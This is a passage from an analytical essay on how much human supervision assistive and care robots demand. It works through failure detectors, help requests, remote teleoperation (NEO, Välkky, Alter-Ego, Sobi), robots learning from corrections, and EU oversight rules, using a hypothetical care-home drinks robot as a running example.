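Going from the strict setting to the middle one takes ten more minutes of the care worker's time per shift and catches 0.6 more failures, or about 17 minutes for each extra failure caught. Going from middle to sensitive takes about 127 minutes for each extra failure. Catching a late cup of tea isn't worth 17 minutes of her time, but preventing a robot from giving the wrong drink to someone with a swallowing problem is easily worth two hours. A home might therefore want the sensitive setting for that resident and the strict one for everybody else, provided the detector can recognise this kind of failure.

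The table also assumes that she answers every call. At the middle setting, two calls in three are false, and the pilots in Wickens and colleagues' study were slow to respond to an alert that had given false alarms. If she ignores half the calls, she saves about six minutes on false ones but misses 1.1 failures a shift instead of 0.2, as if the detector caught only 45% of failures.

*RESCUE* (2026), a test of monitors for robots with vision-language-action models, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. It covers 1,562 runs and 128,340 alternative continuations of them, which show what would have happened with a different intervention. Some monitors scored well on timely failure detection but still weren't worth acting on once the evaluation included false alarms, how common failures were and the burden of intervening.

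### Asking only when help would help

A robot in trouble may recover alone, or a person may not be able to help much. Jiang and colleagues trained their alert system on 134 simulated runs to estimate how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much a person's intervention would add. The system mostly called for help when the first estimate was low and the second was high.

In the ten-minute trials with real people, the robot raised 10.7 alerts on average, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rules. Of its alerts, 63% led to an intervention that got it exploring again, against 47% with the rules. It also covered more ground, 678 square metres against 596 with the rules and 569 with no alerts. So it interrupted people less often without becoming less effective. But it still raised about one alert a minute, and more than a third of them didn't get it exploring again. A corridor should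 be easier than the obstacle-filled outdoor area in these trials, but no care worker could use a robot that raised alerts anywhere near that often.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) also let the robot choose what kind of help to request. Before acting, their robot arm generates ten possible sequences of movements, and a learned simulator predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and picks those that fit the instruction. If one outcome fits, the robot goes ahead. If several fit, it asks a question, such as which of two bins the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take over the controls and correct its movements.

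With Yuan and colleagues' method, a person was needed for 6% of steps when the arm put a cup in a bin and 5% when it inserted a block into a hole. The figures were 10% and 6% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will, and 16% and 26% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control model disagreed. The comparison with the person watching understates the method's benefit because it leaves out the time spent watching. But Yuan and colleagues also count each question as a single step, on the grounds that answering is easier than taking the controls. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but a care worker might have to take off her gloves and find her phone to answer.

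The developers' statistical guarantee is that the options the robot considers will include the right one at least 85% of the time, in situations like those used to calibrate it. Over 40 deliveries, this would allow six in which the robot did the wrong thing or asked for the wrong kind of help, three times as many as the drinks robot gets wrong now. A home could require 99%, but the robot would then have to ask more questions.

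The wording of a robot's request for help affects how long it takes to deal with. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024), robots that ask about the specific thing they are unsure of, such as whether one object is to the left of another, do better than robots that just ask the person to reword the task. If a drinks robot reports "blocked by a chair outside room 4", the care worker doesn't have to work out why it has stopped and can pass the job to whoever is nearest.

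A good message can also reduce the time she spends on false alarms. If the robot sent a picture with each call and she could see within half a minute that nothing was wrong, the 3.8 false calls would take her two minutes a shift instead of 11. Improving the detector to halve the number of false calls would save her only about six minutes.

### Choosing the moment

Most of the drinks robot's failures can wait until the care worker finishes her current task. If her tasks take ten minutes each and the robot fails at a random point in one of them, waiting delays the rescue by five minutes on average. That short delay is worth accepting to avoid interrupting her while she measures medicine or helps a resident to drink. A spill is more urgent because someone could slip on it, so calls need at least two levels of urgency. ARMADA assigns the earliest request in its queue to the next free operator.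 This is fine for towels and marbles, but it would make a spill wait behind an earlier request about a late biscuit.

Waiting also lets some false alarms clear on their own. FLOAT raised one false alarm because the robot was taking unusually long to grasp a mug, but the robot then hung the mug up successfully. If half of the drinks robot's false alarms clear before the care worker is free, she saves nearly six minutes a shift.

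It is harder for the robot to tell when she is free. Jiang and colleagues' system uses information about the robot's movement, its surroundings and when it last raised an alert, but not about what the person is doing. Participants found alerts most useful while they were busy with the photographs, because the alerts reminded them about the robot. But they could leave a photograph at any moment without harming anyone.

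A camera that followed the care worker into bedrooms would show the robot when she was busy, but it would intrude on the residents' privacy. A "busy" button on her phone would be less intrusive, but she would have to remember to press it. The simplest solution may be for the robot to hold non-urgent calls during medicine rounds and meals, since their times are already known.

### Asking whoever is nearby

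A robot can also ask passers-by for help, as the STRANDS robots did when something pressed their bumpers. A visitor already in the corridor could free the drinks robot in a minute, while the care worker would take eight, including the walk. If passers-by handled half of the 1.8 real calls, she would save about seven minutes a shift and they would spend about one minute in total.

Relying on passers-by for help reduces the total time people spend on the robot, but it also moves some of the burden to people who never agreed to it, and the home's figures won't include their work. The passer-by may be another care worker with six residents of her own, or a daughter who has an hour to see her father. Often it will be a resident, and a frail person could fall while trying to push a heavy machine. If the robot keeps getting stuck at the same corner, the person who sits nearest will do most of the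 work.

Jiang and colleagues cite two ideas for getting more help from people nearby. Nanavati and colleagues (2021) modelled how helpful people are likely to be, based partly on how busy they are, which could help a robot choose someone who is less busy. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes making the request playful. This may make the request more pleasant to answer, but if it works, passers-by will spend more of their time helping. In a care home, the robot should probably ask aloud only for things that anyone can do safely, such as moving a chair, and call the care worker if nobody responds within a couple of minutes.

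### Learning from corrections

Helping a robot takes less work in the long run if the robot learns from the help. Yu and colleagues built ARMADA partly to do this. When FLOAT signals a failure, the robot goes back to an earlier point in the task while a person puts the objects back in place. An operator then takes over by remote control, and the corrected run becomes training data for the next version of the control model. They compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system that also learns from corrections but needs a person to watch the robot all the time.

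After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points and Sirius's by 8.8. ARMADA's success rate also improved more than four times as much as Sirius's. ARMADA's intervention rate fell further partly because it started higher. Going back to an earlier point meant that ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round. Someone also still has to pick up the marbles. Yu and colleagues call this a temporary solution and leave robots that can restore the scene themselves to future research.

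Some failures persisted after the retraining because the robot still didn't accurately perceive how a mug was turned or how deeply it had gripped a cup. Showing it the right movement doesn't help much with such errors. Similarly, a drinks robot whose sensors don't detect a low footstool will keep running into it, however often the care worker frees the robot. Her push also teaches the robot less than an operator's demonstration would, as it may show only where the robot went wrong.

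Even when a robot learns to fail less often, its calls for help may fall only slightly. If the drinks robot learns to fail once a shift instead of twice, the same detector makes 0.9 real calls and 3.9 false ones, a total of 4.8 instead of 5.6. About four in five calls would then be false, so the detector has to improve along with the robot. This is one argument for continually resetting the threshold, as FLOAT does.

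### A tutor that learned from its supervisor

A robot can also learn from the choices of a supervisor who controls it, such as the therapist with the keypad. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested this with a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). At first the robot has no behaviour of its own, and the supervisor uses a tablet to choose everything it does. It learns from her choices and begins to suggest actions. The robot carries out each suggestion after a short delay unless she cancels it, so in principle she has less to do as the suggestions improve.

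The robot, a NAO, tutored children aged 8 to 10 in English primary schools. Each child played a touchscreen game about food webs, moving animals towards things they could eat to keep them alive. The robot could encourage the child, recall the rules or hint at a suitable food, and had 655 possible actions. For one group of 25 children, it only gave the initial instructions. For a second group of 25, a supervisor controlled and taught it. For a third, it ran alone, using what it had learned with the second group. The supervisor was a psychology PhD student who didn't know what the researchers expected to find.

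They expected her to accept more suggestions and make fewer choices of her own as the sessions went on, but the numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she chose herself all stayed roughly constant across the 25 children. In her diary and a later interview, though, she reported that the work had become easier, and towards the end she was typing notes while keeping an eye on the tablet.

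Her diary helps explain the difference. In the third session she was cancelling everything to be safe, and ten sessions later she noticed she was still automatically skipping good suggestions. Senft and colleagues conclude that the robot made suggestions too often, which left her too little time to judge them. A detector that calls for help too often has much the same effect on a care worker. SPARC adds the risk that a supervisor who stops paying attention approves whatever the robot suggests.

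The study had only one supervisor, so it can't show whether others would also have kept rejecting good suggestions. Her work didn't shrink while she was teaching the robot, but after a little over three hours of supervised sessions it had learned enough to run alone. In the study's strongest result, the children it then tutored discovered about as many correct pairings of animal and food as those in the supervised group, and more than those whose robot gave no advice.

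It is less clear that the teaching was worth her time. All three groups improved by about the same amount on tests of what animals eat. She and an experimenter also stayed in the room when the robot ran alone, so the study doesn't show that a teacher could safely leave. *LEADOR* (2021), a later account of how the researchers designed the activity, explains that they kept the teacher out of the game so that only the robot interacted with the child. She could therefore give the tablet more attention than a teacher with a class of 24 could spare. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that hand-written or even random prompts might have worked just as well, and those wouldn't have needed a supervisor to teach the robot.

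## Moving supervision elsewhere, or needing less of it

A drinks robot that reports its own failures still needs someone to respond. The care home could leave that to a remote operator who has no residents to look after, or pay somebody to stay near the robot. Either would free the care worker from supervising the robot, but somebody else would still have to do it. The home could reduce the amount of supervision needed by buying a robot whose failures do so little harm that they can wait until the care worker has a spare moment.

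### A household robot with a person behind it

In October 2025 the company 1X offered NEO, a humanoid household robot, for $20,000 or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) said it would fold laundry, organise shelves and fetch things. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through it, and the robot is supposed to learn from the session.

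Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted that human operators would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Road to VR reported in *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that the operators wear virtual reality headsets and take over at times the user has scheduled. Notebookcheck pointed out that 1X hadn't specified which functions would work without operators at launch.

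The arrangement seems to have changed little in the year since. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an October article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. 1X plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, so few households can have lived with one for long.

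An operator who folds laundry through NEO is busy for the whole job, so her fan-out is one. She may still save labour because she doesn't have to travel. Suppose a home care aide needs 15 minutes to reach each client and 20 minutes to do the laundry. The operator saves labour if she does the same laundry in less than 35 minutes, which is 1.75 times as long as the aide takes. Folding shirts through a headset could easily take longer than that, and the aide would also see how the client was doing.

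If an operator costs $20 an hour, 1X's $499-a-month subscription pays for just under 25 hours of this help, or about 50 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. The subscription therefore makes financial sense for 1X only if the robots soon learn to do most chores alone.

### Nurses in headsets

In the 2023 trial of the care robot Välkky in Helsinki, the hospital's own nurses operated the robot remotely. Each nurse sat in a special chair, wore a headset and drove the robot with joysticks, while the robot's head copied her head movements. Most felt sick until the roboticists adjusted the cameras and headsets. The training took far longer than the few hours one manager had expected.

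The hospital hadn't set up a dedicated network, although the head of nursing had repeatedly asked about it. Whenever the signal dropped, Välkky slowed down or stopped and the trainers had to restart it. The connection was worse in the afternoons, which left fewer times for training. Postponed sessions disrupted the nurses' schedules. One nurse told Nettleton and colleagues, "My own work doesn't wait."

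The robot therefore occupied at least a nurse and a trainer at once. On the way to the ward, the people with it also held doors open, called the lift and moved rugs out of its path. Some of this help is normal for a prototype, and the trial was meant to explore what such a robot might do. But the nurses who tried it on the ward struggled to think of anything useful it could do there.

One nurse found that driving the robot took so much concentration on its surroundings that it distracted him from the patient, a problem that better engineering may not solve. If he is right, premise 4, that attention to the robot comes at the expense of the person served, can hold for a remote operator as well as for a carer in the room, even when the robot is working properly.

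A remote operator can also keep a patient company. A patient in his eighties said he would find it repulsive if Välkky fed him, but he was less sure when he considered that a person would be operating it, because he could talk to the operator while he ate.

### Alter-Ego's mixture of modes

Alter-Ego, a two-wheeled humanoid about 120 cm tall, is being tried at a Milan hospital with patients who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. The Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) developed it with the University of Pisa. A clinician can drive the robot with a headset and joystick, or it can work partly or fully on its own.

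The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, divides 40 experiments among four kinds of work. Clinicians drive the robot for remote consultations and rehabilitation sessions in a mock-up of a patient's home. On the ward, it is supposed to deliver small items such as food and drink by itself, give new patients information, and ask them to rate their pain. It also alerts staff when it hears words such as "help" and "thirst".

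The robot still depended on an operator in June, when The Star's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) reported that it would work autonomously from July. The registration lists the study as running from May to November, but Sky TG24's *I robot in corsia* (2026) described the clinical trial as only starting in August.

Staff workload is one of the trial's main outcomes, which is unusual and welcome. The researchers measure it with a questionnaire after each session, with questions on areas including mental demand, effort and frustration. This measures how hard the session felt to the member of staff involved, but not how long somebody on the ward spent freeing the robot or what that person had to put off. The trial also excludes patients with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, who would find it hardest to report a failed delivery.

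In the remote consultations, the doctor who drives the robot is using it to do her own job. Operating it takes no extra staff time, because the patient needs a doctor's time anyway, and the robot saves either the doctor or the patient a journey. But an operator who drives a robot down the corridor to deliver a drink spends as much time on the trip as a care worker would spend carrying the cup.

### How many robots one operator can handle

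An operator can look after many robots only if each one works by itself most of the time and calls her when it gets into trouble. *Zetta-RSR* had one person supervising four robots in training, but a robot that mostly drives around should need much less supervision. The best figures come from *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021), in which a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover was left to patrol one floor of a building for 16 days, 12 of them working days. It covered 66.6 km and spent 71.2 hours away from its charging station.

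When Sobi couldn't solve a problem, it sent a list of supervisors an instant message with a link. Whoever opened the link could drive the robot using its cameras or mark its position on a map, which usually took less than a minute. This happened nine times. If each call took a full minute, Sobi's attention demand was about 0.2%, which gives a theoretical fan-out of around 475.

Supervisors also had to step in four times when Sobi hadn't asked for help. In two cases a software error kept it from receiving the signal to go and charge, in another its programs got stuck restarting one another, and in the fourth it shut itself down after failing to dock. If each of these failures took 15 minutes to fix, the fan-out falls from 475 to about 62. The four unreported failures would then have taken nearly seven times as long in total as the nine that Sobi reported, not counting the time it took to notice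 them.

For drinks robots, the queue of failures waiting for help is likely to limit the remote operator. Suppose each robot has an 80% success rate and fails eight times a shift, and each failure takes a care worker eight minutes to fix. If the operator can fix six of those failures remotely in two minutes each, the care worker handles the other two, and her recovery time falls from 64 minutes a shift to 16. The operator replaces 48 minutes of the care worker's time with 12 minutes of remote work because the operator doesn't have to walk anywhere.

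| Robots per operator | Share of the operator's time on calls | Average wait before she answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 18 minutes |

These waits are calculated assuming that calls come at random and vary a lot in length. But care homes serve drinks at similar times. If half the calls came in the two hours around meals, 20 robots would give the operator 120 minutes of work in those two hours, and the queue would keep growing. A company could spread the load by serving homes in different time zones, or hire more operators for mealtimes and give them other work in between.

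### What an operator can't do from a distance

Supervisors had to help Sobi 13 times, and 12 of those times they could do it over the network. The exception was a failed docking, after which someone had to switch the robot on by hand. A smaller share of a drinks robot's failures would be fixable remotely because, unlike Sobi, it carries things. An operator in another town can drive the robot round a chair, but she can't pick up a cup, mop the floor or bring Mrs Novak a new tea to replace the one her neighbour drank.

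The operator also can't react instantly. The German bottle carrier drives at up to 1.4 km/h, or 39 cm a second. If the picture and her command together take half a second to travel, the robot moves another 19 cm before it responds. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, it would move 60 cm. The robot therefore has to make emergency stops on its own. When the connection fails altogether, as it did with Välkky, the robot needs something safe to do without the operator, and somebody in the building has to find out that it is offline.

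Privacy is the hardest of these limits to remove through engineering. NEO's owners decide when an operator may take control, and can have people blurred in the operator's view or put rooms off limits. Børnich nonetheless acknowledged a risk of security breaches, the Jerusalem Post reports. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X also uses the robots' recordings to improve them, but says that it doesn't sell the data and that owners can opt out. Børnich told Road to VR that privacy is a sliding scale, and that the robot works better the more data its owner gives up.

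These controls may be enough for someone who only wants the shelves tidied, but they conflict with care work. A resident would most want to put the bedroom and bathroom off limits, and those are the rooms where she needs the most help. An operator who sees a blurred figure can steer around it, but can't tell whether the person has swallowed or is wincing. A resident with advanced dementia can't approve a session, so a relative or care worker would have to, which adds to their work.

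### A facilitator on the payroll

A facilitator in the building can do everything a remote operator can't. In most of the trials that used one, the research project supplied and paid the facilitator. A national recovery programme funds the project behind Alter-Ego, for instance. When the funding ends, the home, school or family has to pay for a facilitator, or a nurse or teacher takes on the job without being paid for it.

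Whether a facilitator saves labour depends mostly on how many robots they can run at once. In the Swedish mathematics lessons with Pepper, the facilitator interacted with the pupils about 23 times in each 25-minute session. If each interaction took 20 seconds, the total was less than eight minutes, so one facilitator could in theory have run three robots at once. A class of 24 would then finish its sessions in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of ten hours. But the teacher was also present throughout and talked for about a third of each session, so running three robots at once would take three teachers.

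With one facilitator per robot, the robot can't save labour, but it might save money by replacing an expensive person's time with a cheaper person's. If a facilitator earns two-thirds of a nurse's wage, each hour of facilitating has to free at least 40 minutes of a nurse's time to break even. A drinks robot would fall far short of breaking even, because it would free the care worker from at most 120 minutes of carrying in an eight-hour shift, even if the facilitator took over all the monitoring, recovery and loading. For the same wages, the home could hire somebody to carry the drinks.

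The case for a facilitator is stronger where the robot does something that staff can't. If a shy child will exercise only with a robot, an hour of a facilitator's time gets the child to exercise when an hour of a physiotherapist's wouldn't. That is a reason to pay for the session as therapy, but it isn't evidence that robots reduce staff workload, and a hospital that treats it as such will be short of staff.

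### Making failures cheap

The best interval between checks on a robot depends on its failure rate multiplied by the harm done in each minute a failure goes unnoticed. Making failures a hundred times less harmful therefore lengthens the interval exactly as much as making them a hundred times rarer. For the drinks robot with an 80% success rate, either change would lengthen it from 8 minutes to 77. Doing this through reliability alone would require a success rate of 99.8%. Having the robot carry biscuits, rather than drinks for people with swallowing problems, might have the same effect.

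Designers can reduce the supervision burden by choosing undemanding tasks, making sure the robot can stop safely, letting it restart itself, or leaving corrections to the person it serves.

Stopping safely is easier for some robots than others. Sobi weighs 150 kg, but if it loses power it stays standing on its wheels and at worst blocks the corridor. Humanoids can fall over, and Alter-Ego, which balances on two wheels, also needs power or a prop to stay upright. Stopping may be the most dangerous thing a lifting robot could do if somebody is in the sling.

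Sobi could recover from some failures by restarting itself. Its software constantly checked whether each program was responding, whether the robot could locate itself, and whether it could find a route. When a check failed, the robot tried the simplest remedy first and called a supervisor only as a last resort.

| Problem | Remedy | Times used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route found | Wait and try again | 194 | 71% |
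| | Move backwards | 41 | 49% |
| | Ask a supervisor to drive | 5 | 100% |
| Position lost | Turn slowly on the spot | 76 | 84% |
| | Restart the positioning software and turn again | 12 | 67% |
| | Ask a supervisor to mark the position | 4 | 100% |
| Program not responding | Restart the program | 32 | 63% |

Stuede and colleagues counted a remedy as successful if the robot did not need another within a minute. Sobi tried to fix its own problems 355 times, about 30 times a working day, and asked for help less than once a day. These attempts sometimes made things worse. When its programs got stuck restarting one another, it went through ten restarts in under three minutes, and a person had to break the loop.

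The conditions were easier than in a care home. Sobi patrolled one hallway with some offices during the pandemic, when hygiene rules barred people from touching it, so it didn't have to cope with people hugging it or hanging coats on it. It was also meant to go outdoors, but it couldn't cross the door sills, which were 20 to 30 mm high. The trial still suggests that a robot can handle most everyday navigation problems by waiting, reversing and looking around.

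If the drinks robot cleared six of its eight failures in this way, the care worker would spend 16 minutes a shift on recovery, the same as with the 95% robot. She might not notice the benefit at first, because she could still walk out to the robot six times while it was recovering. A light that showed when the robot was still attempting to recover would probably save her more trips than improving the software further.

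### A robot that only reminds

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report from May, describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They couldn't find enough home care staff.

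The robot, which they call Robbie, spends much of the day on its charger. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian a yes-or-no question, such as whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays an exercise video. It also nudges him to eat lunch and drink water. The chief executive of Hello Robot, its maker, says a humanoid would have raised people's expectations too high.

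Almost any failure here would do little harm. If Robbie stops in the hallway or mishears Brian, Brian misses one workout or Brenda reminds him herself, as she would have done before. A failure that nobody notices would be more serious. Brian needs reminding to drink, so he is unlikely to notice when the reminders stop, and a robot that stayed on its charger for a week would be much worse than one that missed an afternoon. Brenda would have to catch this, but one glance at bedtime would be enough if the robot listed the day's reminders on its screen.

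The report describes one couple sympathetically and gives no figures for failures. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the pilot with federal funding, so the couple have experts nearby, which an ordinary customer wouldn't.

### When the person served does the repairs

In a trial published in September 2026, the people the robot was meant to help also had to keep it running. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, lent a small crocheted robot called Blossom to four students aged 23 to 27 with raised anxiety. Each student was to do four cognitive behavioural therapy exercises a week at home for six weeks. The robot talked and moved, while a website on the student's laptop showed the instructions and collected the answers.

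All four had technical problems. The robot wouldn't connect or turn on, its speech broke off, recordings failed to upload, and the website lost answers or listed finished activities as incomplete. Some students had to restart an activity or type everything in again. Several found it confusing to turn the robot off and on, and wanted pictures showing how. The system did report missing data well. It alerted both the student and the researchers, and the student could repeat that part.

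The students still liked the system. The three who filled in a usability questionnaire two weeks into the trial gave it an average of 87.5 out of 100. Each had a 45-minute introduction and received a $250 gift card for finishing, which may have made them more patient.

No carer had to watch these robots, and no failure did more than waste part of an evening. The work fell on the students instead. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that relying on participants' own laptops and internet connections may shift some technical demands onto them from the researchers. That seems reasonable to ask of a healthy 25-year-old with a laptop, but it is more doubtful for somebody whose anxiety gets worse when things break, and it wouldn't work for most care home residents. The researchers excluded anyone at risk of suicide, for whom an unsupervised robot would be unsuitable.

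People with physical disabilities may have the most to gain from running a robot themselves. IIT says that Alter-Ego's developers are working on a way for patients with ALS to control the robot with whatever movement they have left. A woman with paralysis, for example, might eat with the help of a robot arm that she steers with her head. If the arm picks up the wrong piece of food, she can see the mistake 20 cm from her face and correct it at once, because she knows which piece she wanted. She may spend ten minutes of a 40-minute meal on corrections and still prefer that to having someone else feed her.

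How much time this saves a carer depends on whether the woman can safely eat alone. If she can, a carer who used to spend 30 minutes feeding her and now spends five cutting up the food and setting up the arm gains 25 minutes. If she might choke, someone has to stay within earshot, and the carer may gain only the chance to write notes in the same room. Her time correcting the arm shouldn't count as a loss in the way the care worker's trips to the corridor do, because it is her meal and she is in charge of it. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a robot that made her ask for help every third bite.

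### The heavy work that remains

One objection is that a robot whose failures do little harm will only do minor tasks. Lifting, washing, dressing and feeding people wears carers out, and a mistake in any of these tasks can hurt someone. The Helsinki nurses had hoped that Välkky would take over physically demanding work. 1X says NEO can lift over 68 kg, but Børnich says it can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, so it couldn't bring Mrs Novak her tea.

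Suppose a wife reminds her husband to eat, drink or take his tablets six times a day, at two minutes a time, and spends two and a half hours a day washing, dressing and moving him. A reminder robot that never failed would relieve her of 12 minutes of work out of 162, or about 7%.

The caregiver gains more than the minutes saved. She had to remember to be there at six fixed times a day, which made it hard to go out or sleep in the afternoon. A robot that takes over the reminders gives her longer stretches to herself, provided she trusts it enough not to check. For the heavy work, a care home or family probably has to accept that any robot will need a person beside it the whole time, and judge it by whether it reduces the strain on people's backs.

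### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act affects who has to watch a robot. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, overrule it and stop it. The Act also includes a warning that people tend to rely too much on automated output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

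Many assistive robots probably aren't high-risk in this sense. An AI system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale. Many medical devices meet this test, but according to its registration, Alter-Ego isn't a medical device because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. A machine can qualify if it uses machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting people so that it can stop. A drinks robot that uses an ordinary laser scanner to detect people probably doesn't qualify.

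The Act also lists particular high-risk uses, including assessing what pupils have learned and recognising people's emotions. A robot tutor that grades children could therefore fall under the Act, and so could the NAO therapy robot that responds to a child's feelings.

The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a home or school should check which dates are in force before planning around them.

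The Machinery Regulation is more specific about robots that move around. It applies to machines put on the market from 20 January 2027, so robots already in use by then don't have to change. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information, stop or start the machine, and send it somewhere safe. The machine must warn that person of dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, and it must not run while the function is switched off. The regulation excludes some household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical and radio equipment, which may exempt some robots for private homes.

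The Machinery Regulation describes supervision as remote and not permanent, so nobody has to watch the robot constantly, and one operator could cover several care homes. It also pushes manufacturers towards robots that report their own problems. But the regulation is about safety. A robot that leaves a cup out of reach or skips a resident puts nobody in immediate danger, so the manufacturer could comply even if the care worker is never told about these failures. The operator must also be able to see the machine, in person or on camera, before starting or moving it, which brings back the question of cameras near residents' rooms.

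Whether these duties relieve carers or burden them further depends on whom the home names as supervisor. Neither law sets a staffing ratio, so a home could give a phone and a half-day course to a care worker with six residents and name her as supervisor. She would then be answerable for the robot as well as her residents, with no more time for either. The AI Act's requirement of support would prevent this only if regulators took support to include time. An inspector could check whether the supervisor has enough time by asking what else she was doing when the robot last called for help.
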